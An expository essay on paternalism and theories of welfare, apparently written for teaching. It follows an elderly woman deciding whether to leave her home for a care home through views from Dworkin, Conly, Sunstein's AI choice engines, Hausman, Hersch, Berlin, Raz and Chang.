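On this view the woman stays at home, with an alarm if she wants one. Her children and doctor may tell her everything they know about falls, argue with her, and offer to pay for a trial stay. They may not hide sensors in her house, threaten to abandon her, or keep ordering assessments until one gives the result they want. They should correct any mistake she makes about the risks, and if she becomes delirious they may keep her safe until it passes. If she later decides to move, that is her choice too.

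The two arguments support this conclusion for different reasons, and new evidence could weaken one without weakening the other. Suppose researchers found that nine out of ten people in her position who refused to move, but then had to, were much happier afterwards than similar people who stayed at home. The evidence argument would still support her choice if she had good reason to think she was an exception, but it would be far weaker. Under the rights argument, the choice would still be hers, and someone would only have to tell her about the finding.

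## The view that protection may override choice

Most people who would sometimes override a choice for someone's own good still value choice. But they argue that people often fail to get what they themselves want, and that "it was her decision" can become an excuse for leaving someone to suffer. They disagree about how far intervention may go. Some would only rearrange a person's options, others would take some options away, and a few would steer people towards a better life than the one they want.

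### Means and ends

A driver who wants to live to 90 but keeps forgetting his seat belt is making a mistake about means. A law that makes him wear it helps him get what he already wants. A motorcyclist who has thought it over and ranks riding bareheaded above a longer life has not made that mistake, and anyone who forces a helmet on him has to say that his ranking is wrong. Paternalists about means therefore need to know only what a person is trying to achieve and what would help, while paternalists about ends need a theory of welfare, such as an objective list theory, on which people can be wrong about what is good for them.

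Paternalism can concern a person's means or their ends, and this distinction differs from the one between soft and hard paternalism. A smoker who wants a long life may know the facts and still freely choose to smoke. Stopping him is hard paternalism because his choice is informed and free, but it concerns means because a long life is his own goal.

Many cases fall in between, because people want several things at once. The woman in the care case wants to keep her kitchen, but she also wants to avoid spending a night on the bathroom floor. If her daughter says she has underestimated the risk of a fall, they disagree about means, whereas if her daughter says she cares too much about the kitchen, they disagree about ends. The daughter may move from the first objection to the second without noticing.

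### Defaults and warnings

The mildest version of the view is libertarian paternalism. Thaler and Sunstein, who named it, argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that institutions can steer people towards what is good for them without removing any option. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and people tend to take what they see first. An employer has to decide which pension to give people who never fill in the form. Since somebody must arrange the options anyway, libertarian paternalists would put the fruit at eye level and make the better pension the default, as long as anyone who prefers the cake or the other pension can easily get it. They call this a nudge. A council could nudge the woman by posting a pendant alarm to everyone over 80 who has fallen twice, unless they tick a box to refuse it.

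This is barely paternalism in the sense used so far, because nobody interferes with her choice against her will. Critics reply that a default is still manipulative, because it relies on people's inertia instead of giving them a reason. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, answers that people keep their agency because they remain free to choose otherwise, and that they always exercise it within some arrangement of options. This is a good answer only when refusing is easy, such as ticking a box rather than filling in a twelve-page form. Even if some default is unavoidable, officials still need a way to choose one.

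In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by whether it makes people "better off, as judged by themselves". If this test works, they don't need a theory of welfare. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that they can't rely on it so easily. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, recounts Sugden's example of Joe, who likes cake and fruit equally and takes whichever is at the front of the display. If Joe had the intelligence of Einstein, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, he would still like both equally and still feel like eating whatever was at the front. His original choice was therefore not a mistake, and he has no hidden preference for fruit that a nudge could help him satisfy.

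*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes a similar case from Sunstein himself. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she is happy with it. She would also have been happy if the default had been a more expensive and generous plan. Sunstein accepts that in such cases her own judgement does not single out one default. He thinks the test still works when people had a clear preference beforehand, or when they want help with self-control. Those conditions cover many nudges, but perhaps not the pendant. If the woman would be glad of an alarm that came in the post, and equally content never to have applied for one, the council needs some other reason to send it. The obvious reason, that lying injured for hours is bad for people, is a claim about welfare.

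### Restrictions a person would accept in advance

Gerald Dworkin accepts some compulsion. He starts from Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when the Sirens' song made him beg for release. They did not wrong him by keeping him tied up. Few laws rest on consent that explicit. But we know we are prone to ignorance, weak will and poor judgement, so Dworkin thinks it would be rational to take out "social insurance policies" against ourselves by giving lawmakers a limited power to restrain us. On this account, a restriction is justified if fully rational people would have agreed to it.

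Dworkin uses seat belts to separate two kinds of irrationality. One man thinks he ought to wear a seat belt but doesn't, as Dworkin admits is true of himself. Forcing this man to wear one only makes him act on his own view. Another man knows the risks and insists that the inconvenience outweighs them. Dworkin thinks this second man is giving the inconvenience an irrational weight, unless he is unusual in some way.

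Some invented figures show why. If buckling up takes three seconds and the man makes 1,000 journeys a year, it takes him 50 minutes a year. Suppose it also lowers his chance of dying that year by one in 10,000, and he has 40 years left to live. Wearing the belt that year then adds about 35 hours to his expected life. Refusing it would make sense only if he minded a minute of buckling up about forty times as much as he valued a minute of being alive, and he probably doesn't if he puts up with other small inconveniences, such as queuing for coffee.

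Dworkin adds that if this man were badly hurt, he would look back and admit that the inconvenience hadn't been so bad. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who lose a bet often regret it even if the odds were excellent. It would be fairer to ask him before he knows how the journey will end, or to also ask drivers who were never hurt.

The same arithmetic makes mountaineering look much worse. If an expedition carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of death, it shortens the expected life of a climber with 40 years left by about five months. Yet Dworkin would be far more reluctant to ban climbing than to require seat belts, because a belt takes nothing away from the drive, while a ban would take away something that may be central to the climber's life and sense of who he is. The case for intervening therefore depends on both the size of the risk and what someone has to give up to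 avoid it.

Rational people would be most willing to insure against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, especially those they might make under great pressure. Dworkin suggests, for instance, an enforced waiting period before suicide. In the care case, a similar argument could support a rule against selling an older person's house within six months of her moving into care. This would protect the woman from her children's haste as much as from her own.

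Dworkin doesn't trust lawmakers much, so he also requires them to produce strong evidence of the harm and to use any way of preventing it that doesn't restrict liberty, even an expensive one. The weaker part of his theory is the imaginary agreement. He warns that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values. If the woman's son says that any rational person would have agreed to the care home, he may only be saying what he would want for himself.

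### Coercion for people's own goals

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Conly (2013) goes much further than Dworkin. She would ban cigarettes, limit restaurant portions and cap personal debt. She imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he didn't believe her warning, she would pull his arm away. She thinks many everyday choices are similar. People can read the warning on every cigarette packet without really taking in what it means for them, and about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote.

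She thinks nudges are the wrong compromise. They show little respect for people's reasoning because they work around it, and they leave the harmful option open to those with the strongest cravings. She replies to the charge that coercion is insulting by arguing that judging someone's abilities accurately is not disrespectful. She thinks lawmakers are no wiser than everyone else and have the same flaws, but they are not facing the temptation when they make the law.

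Conly is a paternalist about means only. She rejects objective theories of welfare and wants laws to help people reach their own goals. She answers Sugden's worry about unstable preferences by arguing that our ends are steadier than our choice of means. Someone might take fruit or cake depending on how the shelf is arranged, but rewording a form will not make them think that cancer is fine. She seems right about such broad goals, but their stability does not tell us how to trade one against another. An official who decides how many extra months of life the woman's kitchen is worth imposes his own ranking on two things she values, so a paternalist about means can become a paternalist about ends without intending to.

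Conly would allow a coercive measure only if it meets four conditions:

1. The activity really is opposed to the person's own long-term ends.
2. The measure works, both in stopping the activity and in achieving the further goal, such as better health.
3. Its benefits are greater than its costs, including how much people resent it.
4. It is the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

Her clearest example is New York's ban on adding trans fats to restaurant food. Diners want healthy hearts, hardly anyone has a taste for trans fats as such, cooks could use other fats without spoiling the food, and a year of asking restaurants to change had failed. She is less sure about the city's proposal to stop people buying sweetened drinks with food stamps, because they might pay cash instead. The fourth condition also separates her from Dworkin, who would always choose the measure that restricts liberty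 least. She thinks one clear rule might burden people less than years of hectoring.

Seat belt laws meet the first, third and fourth conditions for most drivers, and whether they work is a matter of evidence. A few people may find the belt unbearable or enjoy the danger. The law does not serve their ends, and since it can't easily exempt them, their loss has to count against it.

A ban on mountaineering fails the first condition for anyone who lives to climb. Conly says that interference tends to be wrong when taking part is much of the goal, so she would let people choose their own spouses and careers even though they often choose badly. But closing a route for two days after heavy snow might meet all four conditions, since most climbers want to come back and climb again.

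Suppose a law required everyone over 80 who had fallen twice to enter a care home. Staying in her own home might be opposed to the woman's ends if she values it only as a place to grow very old in, but not if running her own household is one of those ends. The law would also have to reduce her injuries, not just change where they happen, since people fall in care homes too. It would have to do enough good to justify the misery it caused, and protect her better than an alarm, a stair rail and a brighter bulb on the landing. A general rule would be unlikely to pass all these tests. A compulsory pendant alarm has a better chance, at least for someone who doesn't mind wearing it.

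So even a philosopher who would ban cigarettes gives the woman's children little support. Conly is also mainly defending laws made by elected governments. She would stop a friend from drinking antifreeze, but she does not want individuals correcting one another's lives.

### Lives that are better whether or not people want them

Perfectionists believe that some lives are objectively better than others and that this can be a reason to help people live better ones. Unlike Conly, they can say that the motorcyclist is wrong to value his ride above a longer life. They also believe that someone can lose a great deal without minding, and that people who care about him may have reason to act even when he sees no problem.

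Perfectionists need not be quick to use force. Thomas Hurka counts autonomy among the things that make a life better, so he thinks coercion causes a loss that its benefits must make up for. This is a reason to prefer schools and subsidised theatres to bans. Arneson defended Mill's position in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), but later accepted both an objective view of welfare and some hard paternalism.

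Conly objects that there is no agreed list of goods, and that force could not produce many of the goods people might put on one. A government can bus people to an art museum, but it can't make them care about Titian. She admits that she finds a compulsory national hour of George Eliot attractive, and takes this as a warning about how easily people mistake their own tastes for everyone's good. Her point about force is strong for goods like art and friendship but much weaker for safety, because a seat belt protects drivers whether or not they resent wearing it.

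Perfectionists would permit the widest range of interference but do not clearly favour safety. Climbing takes skill, courage and years of effort, so a perfectionist might worry less about a climber than about a healthy man who spends his days on the sofa. Someone who wants to move the woman to keep her safe would have to show both that some lives are better than others and that a longer, more sheltered life is one of the better ones.

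### Whether the planners would do better

If human judgement is as poor as paternalists say, officials will make mistakes too. Conly discusses the economist Edward Glaeser, who thinks officials will do worse than the people they are trying to protect. A buyer has more reason to avoid a ruinous mortgage than a legislator has to prevent it. Voters take less care over elections than over their own purchases, and lobbyists can sway a few hundred legislators more easily than millions of consumers.

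Conly replies that the buyer also has much more reason to deceive himself. He is imagining parties in the new house, while the legislator can look calmly at the figures. This argument is persuasive about mortgages and cakes, but less so about the care case. The woman has had months to think and is not acting on a craving. Her daughter is losing sleep, and her doctor may fear blame for a third fall but not for a dull year in a care home. The distorted judgement may therefore belong to the people who want to interfere.

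Conly replies that lobbyists corrupt all legislation, and that nobody concludes from this that we should give up having laws. But people without a paternalistic law can still rely on their own judgement, which is usually worth something, whereas abolishing laws against robbery would lead to more robbery. American drug policy is an awkward case for her. She concedes that marijuana prohibition has done enormous harm and brought few benefits, but she blames racism, false fears of violence and disapproval of idleness, not concern for users. Even if she is right about the history, people with those motives can easily present a law as protection. Dworkin cites the same drug laws as a reason to tightly limit lawmakers' power.

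Another worry is that mild measures lead to stronger ones. Conly also discusses the economists Douglas Whitman and Mario Rizzo, who argue that people tend to pick whatever looks like the middle option. If the Options are speed limits of 45, 35 and 25 miles an hour, people choose 35, and once they are used to that, 25 no longer seems extreme. A contribution to Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, applies this to pensions. Automatic enrolment with a right to leave could lead by small steps to compulsory saving, much as smoking bans spread from aeroplanes to bars and then, in some cities, almost everywhere.

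Conly replies that people can drift in this way with any law, and that we can repeal the bad ones, though she admits this is hard. But some of the movement towards stronger restrictions follows from the reasons for the first ones. Feinberg warned that if we accept a little paternalism, it will be difficult to stop before we restrict whisky, cigarettes and fried food. Conly agrees that the reasons for seat belt laws also support other restrictions, and counts this in favour of those restrictions. Anyone who wants to stop at nudges therefore needs a principle, such as leaving every option open, and has to keep to it when a nudge fails.

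### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024) extends his view to AI in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, which proposes AI systems that help people choose when they lack information or are prone to bias. He wants to reduce what he calls internalities, the harms people do to their future selves. A choice engine could ask the woman what she would most hate to lose and take account of her stairs and her two falls. It could then list a rail and a pendant first and the care home further down, while her neighbour might get a different list.

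This would deal with one fault of ordinary nudges: they treat everybody alike. Sunstein (2024) notes that some people would pay not to receive the reports energy companies send to help households save money. Sending the reports only to those who want them and would benefit could do much more good.

Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World*, imagines laws that authorise or even require choice engines. He adds that the engines might consider harm to other people and "nudge or require" consumers to do the same. Such a requirement would not be libertarian, but it would not be paternalistic either, because it would aim to prevent harm to others. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can promote liberal goals by correcting biases while respecting people's autonomy and dignity. He also warns that companies could use them to exploit those biases.

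Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works". Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because the chooser usually knows best. That argument loses its force if an engine can predict a woman's errors and future wants better than she can, even if she remains free to refuse every suggestion. The argument from her right to decide would still hold, as would Mill's point that judgement improves only with use. Someone who accepts the top suggestion for twenty years could keep all her options but lose the habit of weighing them.

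Sunstein could reply that people already leave many decisions to others, often gladly. Conly, for instance, would rather have someone else check food additives so that she can think about things that interest her. This is reasonable for additives, but the woman may not want to hand over the decision about where she lives. Sugden's problem also applies here. If she would be content next year either at home or in the care home, the engine cannot choose between them by predicting what she will want, and its suggestion may determine which she comes to prefer.

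## The view that policy can rest on what all accounts of welfare share

A council deciding whether to spend money on stair rails or care-home places can't wait for philosophers to agree about welfare. Several philosophers have therefore looked for things that are good for a person on every theory, or for ways of measuring welfare that don't depend on any theory. If they found either, officials could act for people's good without first deciding how people ought to live. Safety is an obvious candidate for common ground, since someone who dies early will usually miss pleasures, leave plans unfinished and lose years of friendship.

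### Urgent needs and all-purpose goods

In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), Scanlon argued that the strength of a person's claim on others does not depend on how strongly they want something. He imagined a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. It doesn't follow that other people have as much reason to help him build it as to help feed him. In a later lecture, Scanlon made the more general point that when people argue about what they owe one another, they mostly use shared measures of how well off someone is, rather than the notions of well-being by which individuals judge their own lives.

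One such measure is Rawls's list of primary goods: income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls thought people want these things whatever else they want, so a government can distribute them fairly without asking what anyone will do with them. The list favours no particular theory of welfare, though it isn't perfectly neutral, since a monk has less use for income than a stockbroker.

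Rawls later described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for reasons from their own outlook. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both support freedom of conscience, for instance. Unlike a truce, such an agreement would survive if one side became strong enough to break it. Writers on AI have since borrowed the idea. Rawls had principles of justice in mind, so applying the idea to welfare extends it.

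These measures would help the council decide how to spend its budget. If it can pay for only one thing for the woman in the care case, it has more reason to fit a stair rail than to tune her piano, even if she would rather have the piano tuned. But this ranking concerns what the council owes her. She doesn't have to rank the two the same way, and she may refuse the rail.

### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen objected that primary goods are only means. Two people with the same income can do very different things with it if one can't climb stairs. Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, the things people are able to do or be. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, gives the example of someone with a gallon of petrol. She can use it to drive thirty miles, keep warm for three hours or get two dollars' worth of food, or she can divide it and have a little of each.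 Her capabilities include every combination within her reach, not just the one she picks.

Sen thinks a complete list of capabilities is neither possible nor necessary, and would leave the choice of important ones to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a list. *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being* (Kwarciński, 2019) gives its ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum hopes that people with different outlooks can all endorse it. For example, she wants governments to ensure that everyone can eat well, but to leave people free to fast.

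Her list protects people who have learned to want very little, because it doesn't measure their welfare by their wants. But Hersch groups capabilities with objective list theories, and he seems right to. A hedonist who values practical reason only for the pleasure it brings may support the policy, but would not accept the list as an account of what is good for people.

### Choices as evidence

Economists who identify welfare with satisfied preferences can leave individuals to determine what makes them better off. But as Hausman (2022) notes in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, the findings of behavioural economics undermine this policy. Hausman had earlier suggested treating choices as evidence of welfare, without claiming that welfare consists in getting what one chooses. On his account, a choice is good evidence only if three conditions hold:

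1. The person has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives.
2. The person is a competent judge of what promotes their own well-being.
3. The person is choosing with their own well-being in mind.

This resembles Mill's argument, but Hausman is more explicit about when it fails. The woman may never have heard of fall sensors, and so not know all her options. She has managed her own life for sixty years, which suggests she is a competent judge, though she has less experience of communal living. Her family could easily overlook the third condition. If she stays only because she wants to leave the house to her grandson, or moves only to let her daughter sleep, her choice shows what she cares about but is poor evidence of what is good for her.

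Checking the second condition seems to require some idea of what well-being is. Hausman relies on platitudes about what is good for people, which nearly everyone accepts, and hopes that these are enough. Hersch took up the proposal in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?* (2015), and in his later article he explains why he thinks it fails. Platitudes can also justify relying on evidence other than preferences. Suppose the woman tries the care home for six weeks, honestly reports feeling happier there, and still chooses to go home. It is a platitude that people usually know how they feel, and another that informed adults usually know what suits them. Her reports and her choice therefore both count as evidence, but they favour different options, and her doctor can't use Hausman's account to decide which to follow. In other cases, no measure meets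 the account's conditions.

Officials might instead work out what a person would choose if she made no mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach, which Hausman endorsed in 2012, for assuming that each person contains a rational agent with stable preferences. Sugden's example of Joe, who has no hidden preference between cake and fruit, shows why that assumption is doubtful.

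### Pragmatic subjectivism

In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) try to avoid the dispute by asking what governments may assume about their citizens. They call their position pragmatic subjectivism. They begin with the modest claim that governments should at least sometimes consider how their decisions affect people's well-being, and add that governments must respect citizens as autonomous agents with authority over their personal affairs.

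Haybron and Tiberius think that a government may not assume any theory of welfare, because doing so fails to respect the citizens it must then treat as mistaken about their own good. A government that adopts an objective list has to treat hedonists as mistaken. The problem applies even to subjective theories, which might seem more tolerant, since a government that adopts a desire theory has to treat Aristotelians and many Catholics as mistaken.

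A government may promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. It must also be able to justify its policies to these people, meaning that they would consent if they were moderately well informed and reflective. In practice, policy therefore depends on what people believe is good for them, even if those beliefs do not determine what is actually good for them.

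More precisely, governments should promote people's "personal welfare values", the values a person sees as bearing on their own well-being. The woman may value her garden and her independence as part of a good life for herself. She may also value her church's roof, but if she gives to the roof fund purely for the church's sake, the roof isn't one of her welfare values.

Welfare values also differ from preferences. A smoker can value his health deeply and still prefer the cigarette in front of him. Preferences also adapt to circumstances more easily than values do, so a care-home resident who has stopped wanting to go out may still value fresh air and seeing her friends. Officials therefore can't infer people's values from their choices and need other ways to identify them. In the earlier *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), Haybron and Tiberius suggest several but concede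 that none is canonical, because what a person values is often partly indeterminate. They recommend that national measures of well-being include how people feel about their lives, since so many people value this.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people don't follow any single theory either. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues gave participants stories about people's careers and asked them to rate how well each life had gone for the person living it, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one set, about a gifted painter, the versions differed in whether he was happy, neutral or sad about his work, whether he had ever wanted to be a painter, or how much success he had. All three factors affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. In a second study, which set the factors against one another, happiness again mattered most but was not the only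 factor that mattered.

This supports measuring more than one thing, with some emphasis on happiness. It doesn't show what participants value in their own lives, since they were judging a fictional stranger. The researchers also used professional success to represent objective goods, but friendship or health might have mattered more.

### Hersch's objection

Hersch argues that there is no "theory-free lunch" in welfare policy. A successful theory-free account would have to meet three requirements at once. It would have to cover welfare as a whole, not just health or mood. It would have to give policymakers useful guidance, which means doing more than ruling out obviously terrible policies but not always identifying the best one. And it would have to avoid relying on any theory of what welfare is.

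Hersch finds a fault in each proposal. The philosopher Wren-Lewis suggests treating psychological well-being as a primary good, because people need it to pursue whatever aims they have. Hersch replies that this justifies only policies about people's state of mind, so it isn't an account of welfare as a whole. He also argues that Hausman's account gives too little guidance when different kinds of evidence conflict.

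Pragmatic subjectivism looks more promising. Haybron and Tiberius think that most welfare policy concerns things like health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering, which most people value and which count as good under all the major theories. Hersch replies that if policy keeps to these, pragmatic subjectivism is redundant, because any major theory would lead to the same policy. It is useful only where the theories conflict, and there it faces two problems. Officials have to separate a person's welfare values from their other values without a theory of welfare. They also need a reason to think that people's welfare values are roughly right. Someone might value avoiding all medical treatment, and be wrong that this is good for them. Officials can't claim that such mistakes are rare without a standard for identifying them.

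Sorting values is a less serious problem than Hersch suggests. Welfare values are whatever a person sees as part of their own good, so officials can often ask people what theirs are, though the woman may not know whether she wants to spare her daughter worry for her own sake or her daughter's. The lack of a standard is more damaging because it undermines Haybron and Tiberius's claim that governments will probably promote welfare better by following citizens' values than by following their own. It doesn't affect their claim about respect, since a government can respect someone's view of their own good without knowing whether it is true. But a policy based on respect alone no longer rests on what theories of welfare share. It is much closer to the argument that the woman has a right to decide, applied to her values instead of her choices.

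Kwarciński doubts that the theories overlap as much as Haybron and Tiberius think. Neither pure hedonists nor simple desire theorists start from a list of several goods. Their recommendations come to resemble such a list only if we ask what people would want when fully informed and thinking carefully. He adds that even where everyone agrees that health, happiness, friendship and employment are good, the hard question is how much of one to give up for another. His example is the French debate about whether beaches and swimming pools should ban certain religious clothing. Whatever a town decides will make some people better off and others worse off.

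### A compromise between the theories

Hersch proposes relying on the theories while taking sides between them as little as possible. He borrows an idea from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, who held that every research programme has a hard core that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to revise. Hersch looks for the hard core of each family of theories and combines these cores.

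Hedonists and others who locate welfare in the mind share the core claim that only a person's experiences count. Desire theorists share the claim that only things the person endorses count. Objective list theories are harder to reduce to a single claim. Saying that only objectively good things count would assume an answer to the question at issue, and saying that only human excellences count would exclude Sen. Hersch settles on the requirement that what makes a life go well must actually occur. He combines the three claims and proposes that policymakers treat welfare as "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning real experiences that the person approves of.

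He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One loves ball games, another likes non-contact sports, and the third prefers team sports, so he suggests volleyball.

The compromise handles some difficult cases well. Life in Nozick's tank doesn't count as good, because its events don't happen, and the compromise gives the same verdict as a hybrid theory on the solitary woman in the common room. The hidden sensors are harder for it to handle. Her enjoyment of being unwatched doesn't count, because it rests on an illusion, but the watching can't count as a harm either if it never affects her experience.

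More seriously, something can pass all three tests and still be bad on one of the theories. Freud, thinking clearly in torment, had a real experience that he endorsed, but a hedonist like Bentham would count the pain against it. The grass-counter really counts grass and approves of doing so, but an objective list theorist may still think he is wasting his life. All three friends might also find volleyball boring.

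Hersch offers his account as a reasonable compromise, not as the truth about welfare, and says that no existing measure captures it well. He speculates that the best measure would be an index with a component for each requirement. Such an index would need a rule for combining its components. Kwarciński suggests a rule for a simpler case with two components. He would score people both on how happy or satisfied they are and on objective goods, and treat the lower score as their welfare. To use invented numbers, if the woman scores 8 for satisfaction and 5 for objective goods at home, and would score 4 and 7 in the care home, her welfare is 5 at home and would be 4 in care. Under this rule, cheerful adaptation to bad conditions doesn't count as a good life, and unwanted benefits can't make up for misery. But the rule assumes that a 5 for satisfaction represents as much welfare as a 5 for objective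 goods, which proponents of the competing theories would dispute.

### Whether welfare is one thing

In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, the philosopher Alexandrova (2017) thinks philosophers spend too much effort protecting highly abstract theories from counterexamples, and should work out what well-being amounts to in the particular circumstances of people and communities. She doesn't think this would free researchers from value judgements, because choosing a measure of well-being already requires one. But it might free them from choosing between hedonism and its rivals. A physiotherapist who asks how the woman is doing may want to know about her pain, balance and confidence on the stairs, while a friend visiting after a funeral would be asking about something else.

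Hersch agrees that most decisions, including most policy decisions, don't require a general notion of welfare. But someone has to divide a national budget between health, education, defence and roads. If they care at all about how this affects people's welfare, they need a notion of overall welfare, because one measure for patients and another for schoolchildren won't let them compare the two groups.

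Defenders of Alexandrova could point out that governments pass budgets every year without agreeing on such a notion. Ministers bargain, and voters can remove them. This shows that a government can choose a budget, but not that it can tell which budget would do more for people's welfare. The woman's decision is more like the budget than the physiotherapist's question. Moving might be good for her balance and bad for her friendships, and since she can live in only one place, she has to compare the two effects.

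### Safety as common ground

The argument for safety doesn't require a complete account of welfare. Hersch borrows the philosopher Taylor's idea of a "marker" of well-being, which is anything that constitutes welfare, helps to produce it or reliably accompanies it. A hedonist may value health because it prevents suffering, while a list theorist may value it in itself, but both can accept it as a marker. For similar reasons, death and serious injury are bad on nearly every theory. There are exceptions, such as someone who wants to die and whose remaining life would contain only suffering, but they are rare enough that many policies can ignore them.

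Hersch warns that a marker that only correlates with welfare may stop doing so once a policy targets it. Wheeling a reluctant resident into the garden may not help her, even if older people who go out every day tend to be doing well. Preventing a broken hip is more likely to help, because the injury itself causes pain and keeps people from doing things they want to do.

One can make the argument more precise by rejecting an option if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The table gives invented rankings of the woman's options, with 1 as the best.

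| Option | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home as before | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Home with a stair rail and better lights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Home with monitoring | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Care home | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The rule excludes staying at home with no changes, because the rail and lights are better on all three theories. If a pharmacist noticed that two of the woman's pills together made her dizzy, changing them would be the same kind of improvement, as long as she lost nothing by it. But the rule doesn't rank the remaining options. The care home is best according to hedonism and worst according to desire theory, and monitoring is better than the rail on two theories and worse on the third.

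More evidence could help without settling what welfare is. If a trial stay showed that the woman would be miserable in the care home, a hedonist might rank it last. The rail and the monitoring would then be better than the care home on every theory, and the rule would exclude the care home too. If she unexpectedly loved it and wanted to stay, it might be the best option on every theory.

Even if everyone accepts that safety is good, it doesn't follow that safety should come first, because people can still disagree about how much of anything else to give up for it. People need some safety to have other goods, since the dead can't enjoy friendship or make choices. But this doesn't mean that a little more safety should always come first, because then nobody would cross a road to see a friend.

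Nussbaum's list illustrates the problem. It includes life and bodily health, which may favour the care home. It also includes practical reason, which covers planning one's own life, and control over one's environment, which covers being able to hold property such as a house. Nussbaum thinks governments should secure a minimum of every item, and that a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. If the woman could have adequate health only in the care home, and adequate control only in her own house, then on Nussbaum's view she would lose something important either way.

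But since Nussbaum mainly wants governments to secure capabilities, the list gives the council more reason to offer safety than to impose it. The council could pay for the rail, offer the sensors and keep a place open in a decent care home. The woman would be able to live more safely even if she turned some of these offers down. If her children want to know which offer would be best for her, they have to rely on her judgement or weigh the theories against one another, for example by assigning each a probability of being true.

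## The view that rival goods and rival theories must be weighed

When no option is best on every theory of welfare, someone has to weigh rival goods or rival theories against each other. Two positions on how to do this are easy to confuse. Value pluralists hold that goods such as safety and autonomy are each basic and may have no common measure. Other philosophers think that a single theory of welfare may be right but that nobody knows which, so people should decide as they would under any other uncertainty.

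Weighing rival goods differs from weighing rival theories. If the woman in the care case learned the true theory of welfare, her uncertainty would end, but a conflict between goods might remain, because the theory might imply only that safety and running her own home are both good for her. Someone can also hold both positions, by being unsure whether pluralism is true.

### Goods with no common measure

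Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, gave pluralism its best-known statement in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He thought that people have many ends, some of which conflict, and that no discovery would make them all compatible. He also disliked attempts to hide the conflict by redefining words. If the woman's son told her that she would be truly free in the care home because she would no longer be afraid of falling, Berlin would answer that she might be safer there, and even better off, but less free. He accepted that it can be right to give up freedom for something else, but he still counted this as a loss.

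People who accept several basic goods can still disagree about whether those goods have a fixed rate of exchange. Joseph Raz denied that they do in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, as might be true of a career in law and one as a clarinettist. He also thought refusing certain exchanges is part of valuing some things properly. For example, a man may take a job that keeps him away from his wife for a month, but be indignant if a stranger offers him the same money just to stay away from her.

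The main argument for incommensurability is the small-improvement argument, which Ruth Chang has done much to develop. Suppose the woman has tried a good care home for six weeks, knows what both lives are like, and judges neither better. If her room there and her house were exactly equal, any improvement to the room would make it better than the house. But when the care home offers her the same room with a slightly nicer view, she still doesn't judge it better than her house, because the view is trivial compared with everything else that separates the two lives. So the original room and the house were not equal, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

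The argument relies on her judgements being correct. Perhaps one option is better and she can't tell. Someone who can't tell which of two heavy suitcases weighs more still won't know after adding a sock to one, yet both have exact weights. Defenders reply that scales would show which suitcase is heavier, whereas the woman already knows both lives well and it is unclear what else she could check. The philosopher John Broome offers a third explanation, that "better than" is vague in such cases, much as "bald" is.

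Raz concludes that such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She imagines a care home so bad that it is clearly worse than the house, then improves it in tiny steps until it becomes the good one. Chang argues that a tiny step can't turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so the good care home must still be comparable with the house. Critics point out that removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand either, though removing enough grains does.

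### How pluralists choose

Pluralists think some choices between different goods are easier than this. Keeping a favourite armchair wouldn't justify an even chance of dying within a month, and preventing one bruise wouldn't justify locking the woman in.

When options are incommensurable, Raz thinks a person can choose whichever she wants without making a mistake. Chang thinks she can also commit herself to one, for instance to being someone who grows old in her own home, and that the commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. This describes well how many people settle on a career or a spouse. Chang allows it only when their other reasons don't settle the choice, which avoids the worry that people could create reasons for anything they liked.

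A pluralist also has to keep track of past choices. If the woman leaves the room with the view to go home, and later leaves home for the plain room, each step looks permissible on its own, but she ends up worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by refusing the plain room unless something has changed.

If staying and moving are on a par, her doctor can't say that she is mistaken about her own good in choosing to stay. Forcing her to move would then be a real loss to her and wouldn't give her a better life. But pluralists have no formula for how much the risk would have to grow before the care home became clearly better, and two of them could give very different answers.

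### Acting without knowing which theory is true

The second position requires numbers. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people should give moral theories some credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and take all the theories they find credible into account when they act. They argue this partly because thoughtful people disagree about ethics and people are generally overconfident. In research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

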